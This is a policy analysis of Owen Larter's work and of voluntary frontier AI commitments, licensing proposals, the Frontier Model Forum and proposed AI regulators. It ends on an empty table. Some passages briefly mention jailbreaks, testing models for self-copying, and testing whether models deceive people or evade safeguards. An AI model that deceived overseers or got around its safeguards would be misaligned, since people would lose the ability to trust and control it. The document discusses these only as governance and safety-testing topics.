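# Owen Larter on voluntary frontier AI safety commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

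## The 2023 and 2024 pledges and Larter's roles

Owen Larter is senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind. Before that he worked on responsible AI policy at Microsoft. He works on the governance of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, though people dispute the exact boundary. So far, much of that governance has consisted of rules that companies set for themselves, alone or together, without legal force. The best-known examples are two sets of promises that companies made to governments, the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Microsoft and Google signed both.

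### Larter's career

Larter came to AI from politics and government relations. According to *Owen Larter*, a World Affairs biography from his earlier years at Microsoft, he worked for the UK Labour Party, including in a justice minister's office. He then joined Microsoft's UK Government Affairs team, where he led on cybersecurity and data protection. He later moved to the company's global team and ran an initiative on cloud computing policy.

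Larter was Microsoft's Director of Responsible AI Public Policy by June 2023, when he presented the company's approach in *Emerging trends and considerations on how to govern AI* (Larter, 2023). Most of his slides on governance cover Microsoft's internal rules: six AI principles, a Responsible AI Standard for the people who design, build and test systems, and a separate review of sensitive uses, such as those that could injure someone or threaten human rights. He finished with *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, Microsoft's white paper on regulation.

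Larter spent 11 years at Microsoft and developed its frontier AI policy team, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Owen Larter*. He moved to Google DeepMind between June 2023 and December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), dated December 2025, lists him on the Forum's board under his present title. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on frontier AI safety and security. Its board has one member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Larter still had the same job at Google DeepMind in June 2026, when *Governing the Frontier with Owen Larter of Google DeepMind* (Frazier and Larter, 2026) discussed the Forum's role and how frontier companies form their policies.

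Larter knows from the inside how two of the signatories work, and he helps run the body through which they cooperate. Both companies have also paid him to represent them on policy, which is a reason to read what he writes with some care.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's archive of AI governance documents includes the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the detailed wording of eight pledges, grouped under safety, security and trust.

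Under safety, the companies first promised red teaming, which means deliberately attacking or misusing a model in tests to find its dangers before others do. They agreed to develop a testing regime for all major public releases within scope, and to draw on independent experts as well as their own staff. The testers were to look hardest at five things:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
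- hacking ability
- what happens when a model can use tools or control physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

In the second safety pledge, the companies committed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. To do this, they would set up or join a forum that develops shared standards.

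The two security pledges concern theft and hidden flaws. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. The companies promised to let only staff who need unreleased weights access them, to store the weights securely and to watch for insider threats. They also agreed to use bounties, contests or prizes to reward outsiders who find weaknesses.

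Four pledges are grouped under trust. The companies said they would develop watermarks or other markers of origin so that people can recognize AI-generated sound and images. They also said they would publish a report on every significant new public model within scope, covering its limitations, safety evaluations and adversarial testing results, though they could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The seventh pledge was to prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy. The eighth was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which required little change from companies that already hoped to sell AI for such purposes.

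The scope is narrower than the list suggests. Where a pledge mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these pledges covered no model already on the market on the day of the announcement. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is fixed and later flagship models easily exceed it. If it refers to the day of each release, these pledges don't apply to a new model that is less powerful than a rival's best, however capable it may be.

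Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, differs from the one the original seven signed in July. It compares a new model with the same company's previous best, which brings in firms well behind the leaders. It is also looser in places. For example, testers need to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to a model's capabilities and use.

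The companies said they intended the July pledges to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks would require new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. Officials were already drafting an executive order and said they would pursue bipartisan legislation.

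Outside reactions at the time also focused on the pledges being voluntary. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published comments three days after the announcement in which the researcher Michael Depp complained that the administration had so far produced mostly nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks. Depp wrote that going further would require action by Congress and an international agreement on more than principles. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine were more generous in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They expected binding rules to take time and credited the pledges with "some measure of accountability" in the meantime.

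### What Microsoft added

Microsoft (2023) endorsed all eight pledges and made further ones of its own in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, a 13-page document with 14 numbered commitments. Larter was working on AI policy at Microsoft around this time, but the document has no named author and its positions are the company's.

Some of the 14 are promises about Microsoft's own conduct. Before training a highly capable model, the company would write a safety plan, and before releasing one, it would have outside experts red-team it. These promises covered models that Microsoft "may train itself in the future". For the OpenAI models it offered through its cloud service, it would refer customers to OpenAI's own test results. Microsoft also promised an annual transparency report, and "safety brakes" for any system in which a highly capable model controls critical infrastructure,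 so that people could always disengage it.

In other commitments, Microsoft promised to support government action. The eighth goes furthest, backing a licensing regime for highly capable models. Companies would need government permission to develop or release certain models, or to run the computers that train them. A new regulator would oversee the regime and would first decide which models it covers, based on their capabilities or the computing power used to train them. Microsoft thought a capability test would hold up better over time, and wanted to exempt the great majority of existing models.

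A developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test it at several checkpoints before release. The remaining risk would determine how widely the developer could deploy the model, and monitoring would continue after deployment.

Microsoft argued that a government could enforce all this only by regulating datacenters as well. Their operators would need licences too, and to get them would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls. For sensitive uses, operators would have to know who their customers were, much as banks do. They might also report any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run. The company added that national rules would need international cooperation,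 because people can easily move model weights across borders.

This scheme is much more demanding than anything in the White House text. But Microsoft committed only to "support the development" of such a law, which it could do by arguing for one. It did not promise to follow the scheme's rules before they became law, for instance by notifying the government of its own training runs.

### The Seoul commitments

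On 21 May 2024, ten months after the White House event, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of pledges at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 signatories, which were the seven original White House companies plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

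The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It begins by restating the eight White House pledges, in nearly the same words, as "current best practices" that the companies will implement. It then adds new commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies organized their promises around three outcomes: managing risks effectively, being accountable for doing so, and being suitably transparent to outsiders.

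Most of the substance falls under the first outcome, which sets out a series of steps. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights more tightly. Finally, it compares the remaining risk with the threshold and proceeds only if the risk is lower. If no available measure can achieve that, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

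The companies left themselves free to base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a point at which a model's abilities in biology may call for further assessment or stronger protections. Such a threshold is easier to test than an estimate of risk, because evaluators can measure what a model does without predicting who will misuse it. Under the Seoul text, however, a company may still deploy a very dangerous model that has crossed a threshold if it judges that its safeguards are good enough.

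In the UK government's release that day, executives other than Larter spoke for both of his employers. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, said the commitments would help establish best practices among leading developers, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, stressed that companies must keep adapting their frameworks. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

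### How the two sets compare

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies agreed to test for a list of specific dangers, but no finding would have obliged them to hold a model back. They accepted such an obligation in Seoul in 2024, but the Seoul text has no list of dangers and refers only to "severe risks". Each company decides which risks those are and how much of each is tolerable, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both still keep their commitments.

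The Seoul commitments are clearly stronger on deadlines than the White House pledges. The companies made the White House pledges with immediate effect but set no date for fulfilling them. The Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Outsiders could then easily check whether each company had published a document, but the deadline tested nothing more. Microsoft also set a date in its separate list, saying that it would report to the White House with Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2023 on progress towards standards for safety evaluation.

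Both sets of pledges are weak on outside checks. Under the White House pledges, independent experts take part in red teaming, but the companies choose the experts and write the reports. The Seoul signatories agreed to consider results from outside evaluators and governments, again "as appropriate", and to share with trusted bodies some of what they could not publish. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, which a company could do by saying that no outsiders take part.

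Neither text sets a penalty or names anyone to investigate a breach. The second Seoul outcome is that companies are "accountable", but the only paragraph under it is about internal governance, which means assigning roles, responsibilities and resources within the firm. The signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they tell the public and give reasons, so a company can loosen its framework without anyone's permission.

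## Larter's case for law on top of company pledges

Larter has said a great deal in public about the rules governments should make for AI, but almost nothing about the pledges companies have made to governments. He is not known to have publicly named the White House or Seoul commitments, though he has had chances to. In October 2023 he sat on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference, where another speaker described the White House pledges. Digital Watch's machine-written summary of the session, *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023), contains no comment on them from Larter. In February 2026 an interviewer asked him how the AI summits' high-level commitments turn into policy. In his reply, in Infinity Compliance's *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*, he praised the latest summit for its attention to access and languages and did not mention what companies had promised in Seoul.

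### The argument in the House of Lords

Larter made his fullest case for regulation on 14 November 2023, in evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. Rob Sherman, a vice-president for policy at Meta, appeared alongside him. In the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Larter mostly says "we" because he was speaking for Microsoft, which had already settled its position. In July it had promised to support a licensing regime. In September its president, Smith (2023), told US senators that Microsoft backed the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, a Senate proposal for licensing under an independent oversight body. In October the company endorsed a coordinated global version in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023).

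Larter's argument began with the state of safety research. The transformer, the design underlying large language models, dates only from 2017. He said that the technology had advanced quickly since then and that safety work needed to keep progressing. For example, he considered it an open question how to red-team and evaluate a highly capable model well enough to be confident of finding its risks. This is a good reason for caution, but it also complicates his own proposal, because a regulator would have to license models based on the same immature tests.

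Larter wanted regulation to follow the structure of the technology, which he divided into applications, models and infrastructure. Applications are the products people use, such as Bing Chat or a system that helps a bank decide on a loan. He thought existing laws and sector regulators could handle these, since the risk depends on the use. He wanted more thorough testing for systems that make decisions about loans or places in higher education, because a bad decision there can do much more harm than a poor music recommendation.

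Models are harder to regulate this way. A single model can sit beneath thousands of applications, and someone who wants to misuse it may not go through any of them. For models Larter proposed licences, but only for future ones that went beyond the capabilities of the day and might pose serious risks. To get a licence, a developer would have to:

- test and red-team the model thoroughly before release, and deal with any risks it found
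- protect the model so that nobody could steal it and misuse it
- share information with governments and others about how the technology was working

The operators of the supercomputers that train and run these models would need licences too, and would have to give them top-level security.

The three requirements for developers closely match commitments Microsoft had already made at the White House. The licence would mainly change who decides whether a model can be released, because a developer that failed to meet the requirements could not legally release it. Larter had previously presented company rules as preparation for law. In his June 2023 slides, he traced Microsoft's internal programme from its Aether Committee, founded in 2017, to the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2022, and described the standard as a durable framework for, among other things, "evolving regulatory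 requirements".

In the hearing, Larter did not say who would grant the licences, how that body would identify a model above the threshold, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. When Baroness Harding asked who should be liable if something went wrong, he said that responsibility would have to be shared along the whole chain. He said developers should be open about what a model can and cannot do, and the companies that build on it should answer for how and where they use it.

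Larter was also cautious about open-source release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. He said Microsoft supported open source and released some of its own models that way. But he thought open release "may likely not be appropriate" for more capable models that someone could use to carry out a cyberattack or to make a bioweapon more easily. He did not call for a ban, but his licence might have amounted to one for the models it covered, since a developer that published a model's weights could hardly meet the requirement to protect the model from theft.

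### Sherman's alternative and the charge of capture

Sherman agreed with most of this, including stronger protections against greater risks, but questioned the licences. He said companies as large as Microsoft and Meta could cope with a system that requires approval in advance, but smaller ones could not manage the extra overhead, so licensing would limit competition. He preferred a legal duty to test models before release, with further requirements if the results crossed a set threshold. A company would have to document all this, and a regulator could inspect the work, but the company would not need government approval first.

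Baroness Harding compared this idea with company accounts, which must meet a clear standard but don't need government sign-off. Sherman said that was "exactly right". The comparison is a little too favourable to his scheme, because an outside auditor examines a large company's accounts before they go to shareholders, whereas Sherman described no outside check before a model's release. His scheme also needs agreed standards for testing, and he said reaching them was one of the big next steps after the safety summit at Bletchley Park two weeks earlier.

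The strength of his point about competition depends on where the licensing threshold is set. In 2023 only a few rich companies could train a model beyond the existing frontier, and the paperwork would have cost them little compared with the computing. But a threshold fixed at the level of November 2023 would by now cover many models, including ones that anyone can download. A threshold that rose with the frontier would spare smaller developers, but it could leave out dangerous models, as the White House pledges may do. Sherman remarked that nobody could agree on what a frontier model is, which is a problem for both his own threshold and Larter's.

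Critics of licensing often make a broader charge of regulatory capture, where an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests. The leading AI companies employ many of the experts a new regulator would need and run the tests it would probably adopt, so they could shape the requirements around what they already do. Microsoft also operates AI supercomputers and could expect to be among the first to get a licence for them. Larter used the argument about competition where it helped Microsoft, but did not apply it to licences. When Lord Foster pressed him on whether companies should pay for the copyright material they train on, he warned that if data became very hard to obtain, only "very, very large companies" would be able to train large models.

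Sherman's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it had released its LLaMA models openly and licensing threatened that strategy. The interests on both sides are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show which side is right. A licensing rule can favour big companies and still make the public safer. The danger of capture is a stronger argument for giving the regulator its own experts and money than for having no regulator.

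In its final report in February 2024, the committee called the risk of regulatory capture real and growing, and asked for stronger safeguards within government and the regulators. It advised against extensive new legislation aimed solely at large language models, because the technology was too new and uncertain. But it did not think voluntary commitments would be enough, and it recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models.

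### One dangerous model under three systems

Suppose a company's testers find that its new model can guide someone with modest training in biology through making a dangerous pathogen. Engineers add safeguards that block most such requests, and the managers want to release the model before a rival releases a similar one.

| | Seoul commitments | Larter's licence | Sherman's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
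| Who decides on release? | The company | The regulator | The company, once it has met its legal duties |
| Who checks? | The company's staff and any outsiders it invites | The regulator, relying partly on the company's tests | The company, then possibly a regulator |
| What if the risk is too high? | The company has promised to hold the model back, but nobody can make it do so | The regulator refuses a licence and release is illegal | Extra requirements apply, but Sherman did not say that a regulator could block the release |

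Under the Seoul commitments, a company's managers judge the risk themselves, perhaps through a formal process. For example, AGORA notes that Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review frontier models before release. However, both companies gain from releasing those models. If managers go ahead with a model they know to be too dangerous, they break a promise and risk bad publicity.

Under the licence Larter proposes, the company would have to take its results to the regulator, which could ask for better safeguards or refuse the licence. The regulator would still depend heavily on the company's own testing. If the testers had missed the model's skill with pathogens, the company would probably have got its licence.

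Sherman's scheme would require the company to run the assessment and keep a record of it, so the managers could not legally skip the tests or hide the result from an inspector. But they could release the model if they judged the safeguards good enough, and the regulator might not disagree until after the release.

How much that delay matters depends on the kind of release. A company can quickly withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, or tighten the safeguards, but if it has published the weights, people all over the world may have copies that no inspector can get back. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether companies could recall an unsafe model, and Sherman answered that the main protection was to think about the dangers before release. Approval in advance is clearly the better rule for an open release of a model this dangerous. Sherman's scheme might work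 nearly as well for a model that stays on the company's servers, provided the regulator could order the company to withdraw it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Developers could avoid a national licence by working from a country that does not require one. Larter told the Lords that the key elements of different countries' rules would have to work together. Three months earlier he had been one of 12 co-authors of a detailed plan for this. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed to extend "a standards, licensing, and liability regime to the global level". Larter was not one of the three corresponding authors, and according to a note on the first page, the paper does not necessarily represent the views of the co-authors' employers. It is therefore evidence of ideas he was willing to put his name to, not of Microsoft policy.

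The plan is a form of jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies countries' oversight of AI and leaves individual companies and models to national regulators. It would work in five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for frontier AI, after talks with regulators, researchers, industry and civil society.
2. They create an International AI Organization, which checks whether each country's oversight meets the standards and certifies those that pass.
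3. National regulators apply the standards to the companies in their own countries. A government that lacks the staff can ask the new organization to monitor companies on its behalf.
4. Participating countries ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into them anywhere in the supply chain. They can also stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
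5. After a transition period, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law in order to keep its certificate.

The fifth step, which the authors offer as an option, is meant to encourage enforcement. Countries often fail to enforce international agreements because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so each government would rather leave the job to others. Under this plan, a government that failed to impose the restrictions could lose its own certificate, and with it free access to the other members' markets, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

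Trager and colleagues modelled the certification plan on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. Digital Watch's summary of Larter's October 2023 remarks also mentions the aviation body as a possible model for AI. Under the certification plan, national officials would deal with the companies, whereas a system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would use international inspectors. Trager and colleagues expected the use of national officials to reassure countries with leading AI companies, which would worry about secrets leaking through international inspectors.

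The import ban is the plan's weakest part. Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but they cannot tell by looking at a car or a medicine whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country. Importers would have to trace the use of AI through all their suppliers, and some would lie or not know. Model weights cross borders over the internet without going through customs. The ban might still pressure governments that want to export, but it would do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a dangerous model.

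The threat also works only if enough large economies join. If the United States or China stayed out, the members would have to give up a huge amount of trade or drop the rule. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start the system and bring in more countries over time, but a small group would have the least power to make others join.

Another gap is that the plan covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. The stated reasons, that private companies do most frontier development and that arms control would take longer, are sensible enough. But a government that disliked the rules could take over a project and call it military. Certification also provides little information about any one model, so the model in the made-up case above could easily come from a certified country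 whose regulator had made a mistake.

The authors recognized that governments might use the organization for unrelated political ends, or use its monitoring to obtain other countries' technology. They therefore wanted its board to include countries with and without frontier AI, as well as technical experts and civil society. They also made the plan conditional on enough countries agreeing on minimum standards. They hoped a global summit would set the milestones, with the organization's structure agreed within six months. The Bletchley Park summit took place that November, but governments have not created the organization.

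### What Larter has argued at Google DeepMind

Larter seems to have stopped arguing for licensing in public since he joined Google DeepMind, though he does not appear to have rejected the idea. In December 2025 he helped lead the company's public case for working with governments by co-writing two posts about partnerships with the UK. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) described a broad collaboration. A day later, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum of understanding to work together on safety and security research, which is far from a requirement to get the government's permission.

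In the February 2026 interview reposted by Infinity Compliance, Larter still wanted developers to test for dangers and reduce them before release, and he was pleased that people at the summit in India were paying attention to standard methods for doing so. This is close to the first condition of his 2023 licence, but he did not mention a regulator that could refuse permission. He said Google DeepMind uses its own safety framework to watch for dangerous capabilities. He also said that the EU had regulated first and gone "a little bit further", and that California and New York now had rules for frontier models. He did not say whether any of these laws went too far or not far enough.

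His definition of a frontier model had also become looser. In 2023 he wanted licences for models more capable than any that existed then. In 2026 he described frontier systems as the most advanced ones "that exist at any one point", and warned that it was easy to get caught up in semantics. A definition that changes as models advance is fine for a company deciding which of its new models to test most carefully, but it would be a poor basis for a licence.

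In a 2026 podcast that The American Bazaar wrote up, Larter said governments would play "a really critical role", but his main explanation was that they should lead in using AI themselves. He also compared the standards that AI agents will need with the open standards that helped the early internet grow. In the March 2026 episode *A Crash Course on AI Standards with Google DeepMind's Owen Larter*, he and Allen discussed how standards relate to laws such as the EU AI Act. Neither that episode's description nor the one for the June interview with Frazier and Larter mentions licensing.

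Larter still works on regulation, leading Google DeepMind's efforts to shape it in the US, UK, EU and globally, according to his Ditchley biography. He has probably had plenty of chances to argue for licences, but it is hard to tell whether he has changed his mind or is simply representing a different company. Others are still debating the idea, and a Lawfare podcast has discussed whether licensing like the US Food and Drug Administration's is inevitable for frontier AI. Google DeepMind has also moved towards outside checks. Its head, Demis Hassabis, published a plan for regulation in 2026, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three want independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagree about the federal government's role.

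## What the Frontier Model Forum can and cannot do

The leading AI companies already have a joint safety body, though a much weaker one than Hassabis wants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after promising at the White House to set up or join such a body. Rivals can use the Forum to compare test methods and warn each other about threats. But neither its founding announcement nor its 2025 annual report gives it any power to inspect or fine members, or to stop a release.

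### Aims, members and board

In a joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, the four founders said they wanted to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge about risks with governments and others, and support applications for problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum's annual report no longer lists supporting such applications among its mandates. The Forum now concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks. This is a sensible choice, because a company can look for cancer treatments without its rivals' help but can't protect the public from a dangerous model that a rival releases.

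The original members had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute. The founders defined frontier models as ones that exceed the most advanced existing models, so on a literal reading no company, including the founders, could have qualified. Under the present criteria, which avoid this problem, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. Amazon and Meta have joined since 2023. The track record requirement is the closest the Forum comes to a safety standard, but the published version sets no minimum and mentions no later check on existing members.

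All six board members work for member companies. Larter's colleagues on the board include Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; and Sasha Baker, who leads national security policy at OpenAI. Most of them are policy staff, so they probably have more say over a joint paper than over a model's release date. The founders also promised to set up an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months, but the annual report, from more than two years later, doesn't list one.

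Larter's views on the Forum are hard to find. The description of Frazier and Larter's June 2026 Lawfare interview lists the Forum as a topic but includes none of Larter's opinions about it. As a board member, he shares responsibility for the Forum's direction, but its publications are joint work by rival companies and don't show what he personally thinks.

### What the Forum has produced

The Forum is small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and it relies heavily on its members' experts. Its four workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks.

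Most of the Forum's output is written guidance. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies met regularly and helped shape three short papers. One, from December 2024, classifies the ways to test a model's biological abilities. Another, from March 2025, suggests which test results companies should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep to themselves. The third, from May 2025, describes an emerging industry consensus on a threshold for biological risk. The Forum also published a paper on companies' basic security practices in July 2024 and one on AI for cyber defence that November.

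The Forum's work on safety frameworks is the most relevant to the Seoul commitments, since every signatory had to publish a framework. The Forum produced four short papers on what frameworks should contain and how to test models. It followed these with four longer reports on assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, reducing risks and using outside assessors. Companies are free to ignore this guidance, but frameworks that use the same terms are easier for outsiders to compare.

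In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as the people who try to break into companies' systems and the methods they use
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own

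If OpenAI's testers find a prompt that gets past the company's safeguards against questions about pathogens, the same prompt might well work on Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI can warn both companies so that they can fix the weakness before an attacker finds it. This is useful, and no company could do it alone. But the annual report doesn't give the number of warnings members exchanged, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The agreement covers only the member companies, although the Forum's mandate includes sharing with governments and civil society.

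The Forum also supports outside research through the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors started in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Companies, regulators and academics can all use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help someone make a bacterial weapon.

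The Meridian Institute, a separate organization, ran the fund until 2025. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June that it was closing. The companies' own association now manages money meant partly for independent evaluations of their models. This gives researchers who hope for another grant a reason to soften their criticism, though it doesn't make their research bad.

### Arguments for and against the Forum

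At the launch, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the Forum was "well-positioned to act quickly". Its members know things that governments don't. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, a news report on the launch (Confino, 2023), Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said that regulators "will always be behind" because only insiders know exactly how a company built its system and what data it used.

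The Forum's record on speed is mixed. It can publish advice without waiting for a legislature, but its members took 20 months to sign their information-sharing agreement. By then the EU's AI Act had been in force for seven months, though that law had taken more than three years to pass. Rivals evidently find it easier to agree on general advice than on sharing sensitive information.

Fagan also warned that the Forum could act as a lobby. He said he assumes that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, and that companies are there for their shareholders. But he thought policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence because they make the rules, and he expected them to treat the Forum with caution while using its expertise. This depends on a government having enough experts of its own. Without them, officials will struggle to tell good advice from self-serving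 advice. In July 2026 Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that the head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had resigned after about three months, and that observers believed the centre had lost influence.

Other critics object that companies would be judging themselves. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" because it creates conflicts of interest. He was talking about the new body that Hassabis has proposed, but the Forum has the same conflict and fewer checks. The Forum's defenders can fairly reply that it only gives advice and never certifies a model as safe, so its members have no safety decision to influence. But this also means the Forum can't replace a regulator.

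Bengio also responded to Hassabis's proposal. He wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the new body's standards, and a clear plan for making the system mandatory. The Forum offers neither. It does bring outside experts into its biology work, and it has published advice on third-party assessments. But nobody from outside the companies has a seat on its board.

### What competition law allows

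Competition law also limits what the Forum's members can agree to do. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output. For shared technical standards, they usually weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. Warning a rival about a jailbreak therefore carries fairly little legal risk, but a pact to delay everyone's next model is much riskier because it looks like an agreement to limit output, even if the companies have good safety reasons for it.

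On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case will be difficult to make because executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. But three of the four defendants belong to the Forum, and even a weak lawsuit could make their lawyers nervous about what their colleagues discuss there.

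The companies' leaders disagree about how much of a problem this is. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because comparing test methods probably needs no waiver but a joint pause might. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would learn from guidance which talks the government accepts, but private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, could still sue.

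Government supervision can give companies stronger protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission authority over them. An AI safety body would need a similar law, or a court willing to extend the reasoning, before its members could rely on the same protection.

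### What Google and Hassabis propose

Google and Hassabis have each proposed a new body modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces binding rules, with funding from the industry and supervision by the SEC. Neither proposal is evidence of Larter's views, since Google published its plan as a company and Hassabis published his under his own name.

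Google published its plan on 25 June 2026 in a white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. It called the new body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model could count as frontier if its developer had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. A test of dangerous capabilities would soon replace this threshold, because computing power is a poor measure of risk.

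Each member would publish a safety framework, and outside auditors would check every year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a significantly new model, the company would have to attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. Once the FARO had developed good technical standards, auditors could check models against them too.

The early audits would be fairly weak. They would check whether a company had followed its own rules, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. Companies could also respond to problems before auditors finalized their reports, and only the FARO would receive the results. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but it would also hide evidence of ordinary carelessness from the public. It isn't clear that a company would have to accept an audit. Kent Walker, Google's president of global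 affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

On 14 July Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which put more weight on testing the models themselves. Companies would at first volunteer their models to a "Standards Body" for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open.

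The body would test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for signs that they deceive people or evade their safeguards. It would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter. Hassabis eventually wants it to write its own secret tests, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have already seen. He also said the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. An agreement of that kind would carry the most legal risk for the Forum's members if they made it by themselves.

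| | The Forum in December 2025 | Google's FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body |
|---|---|---|---|
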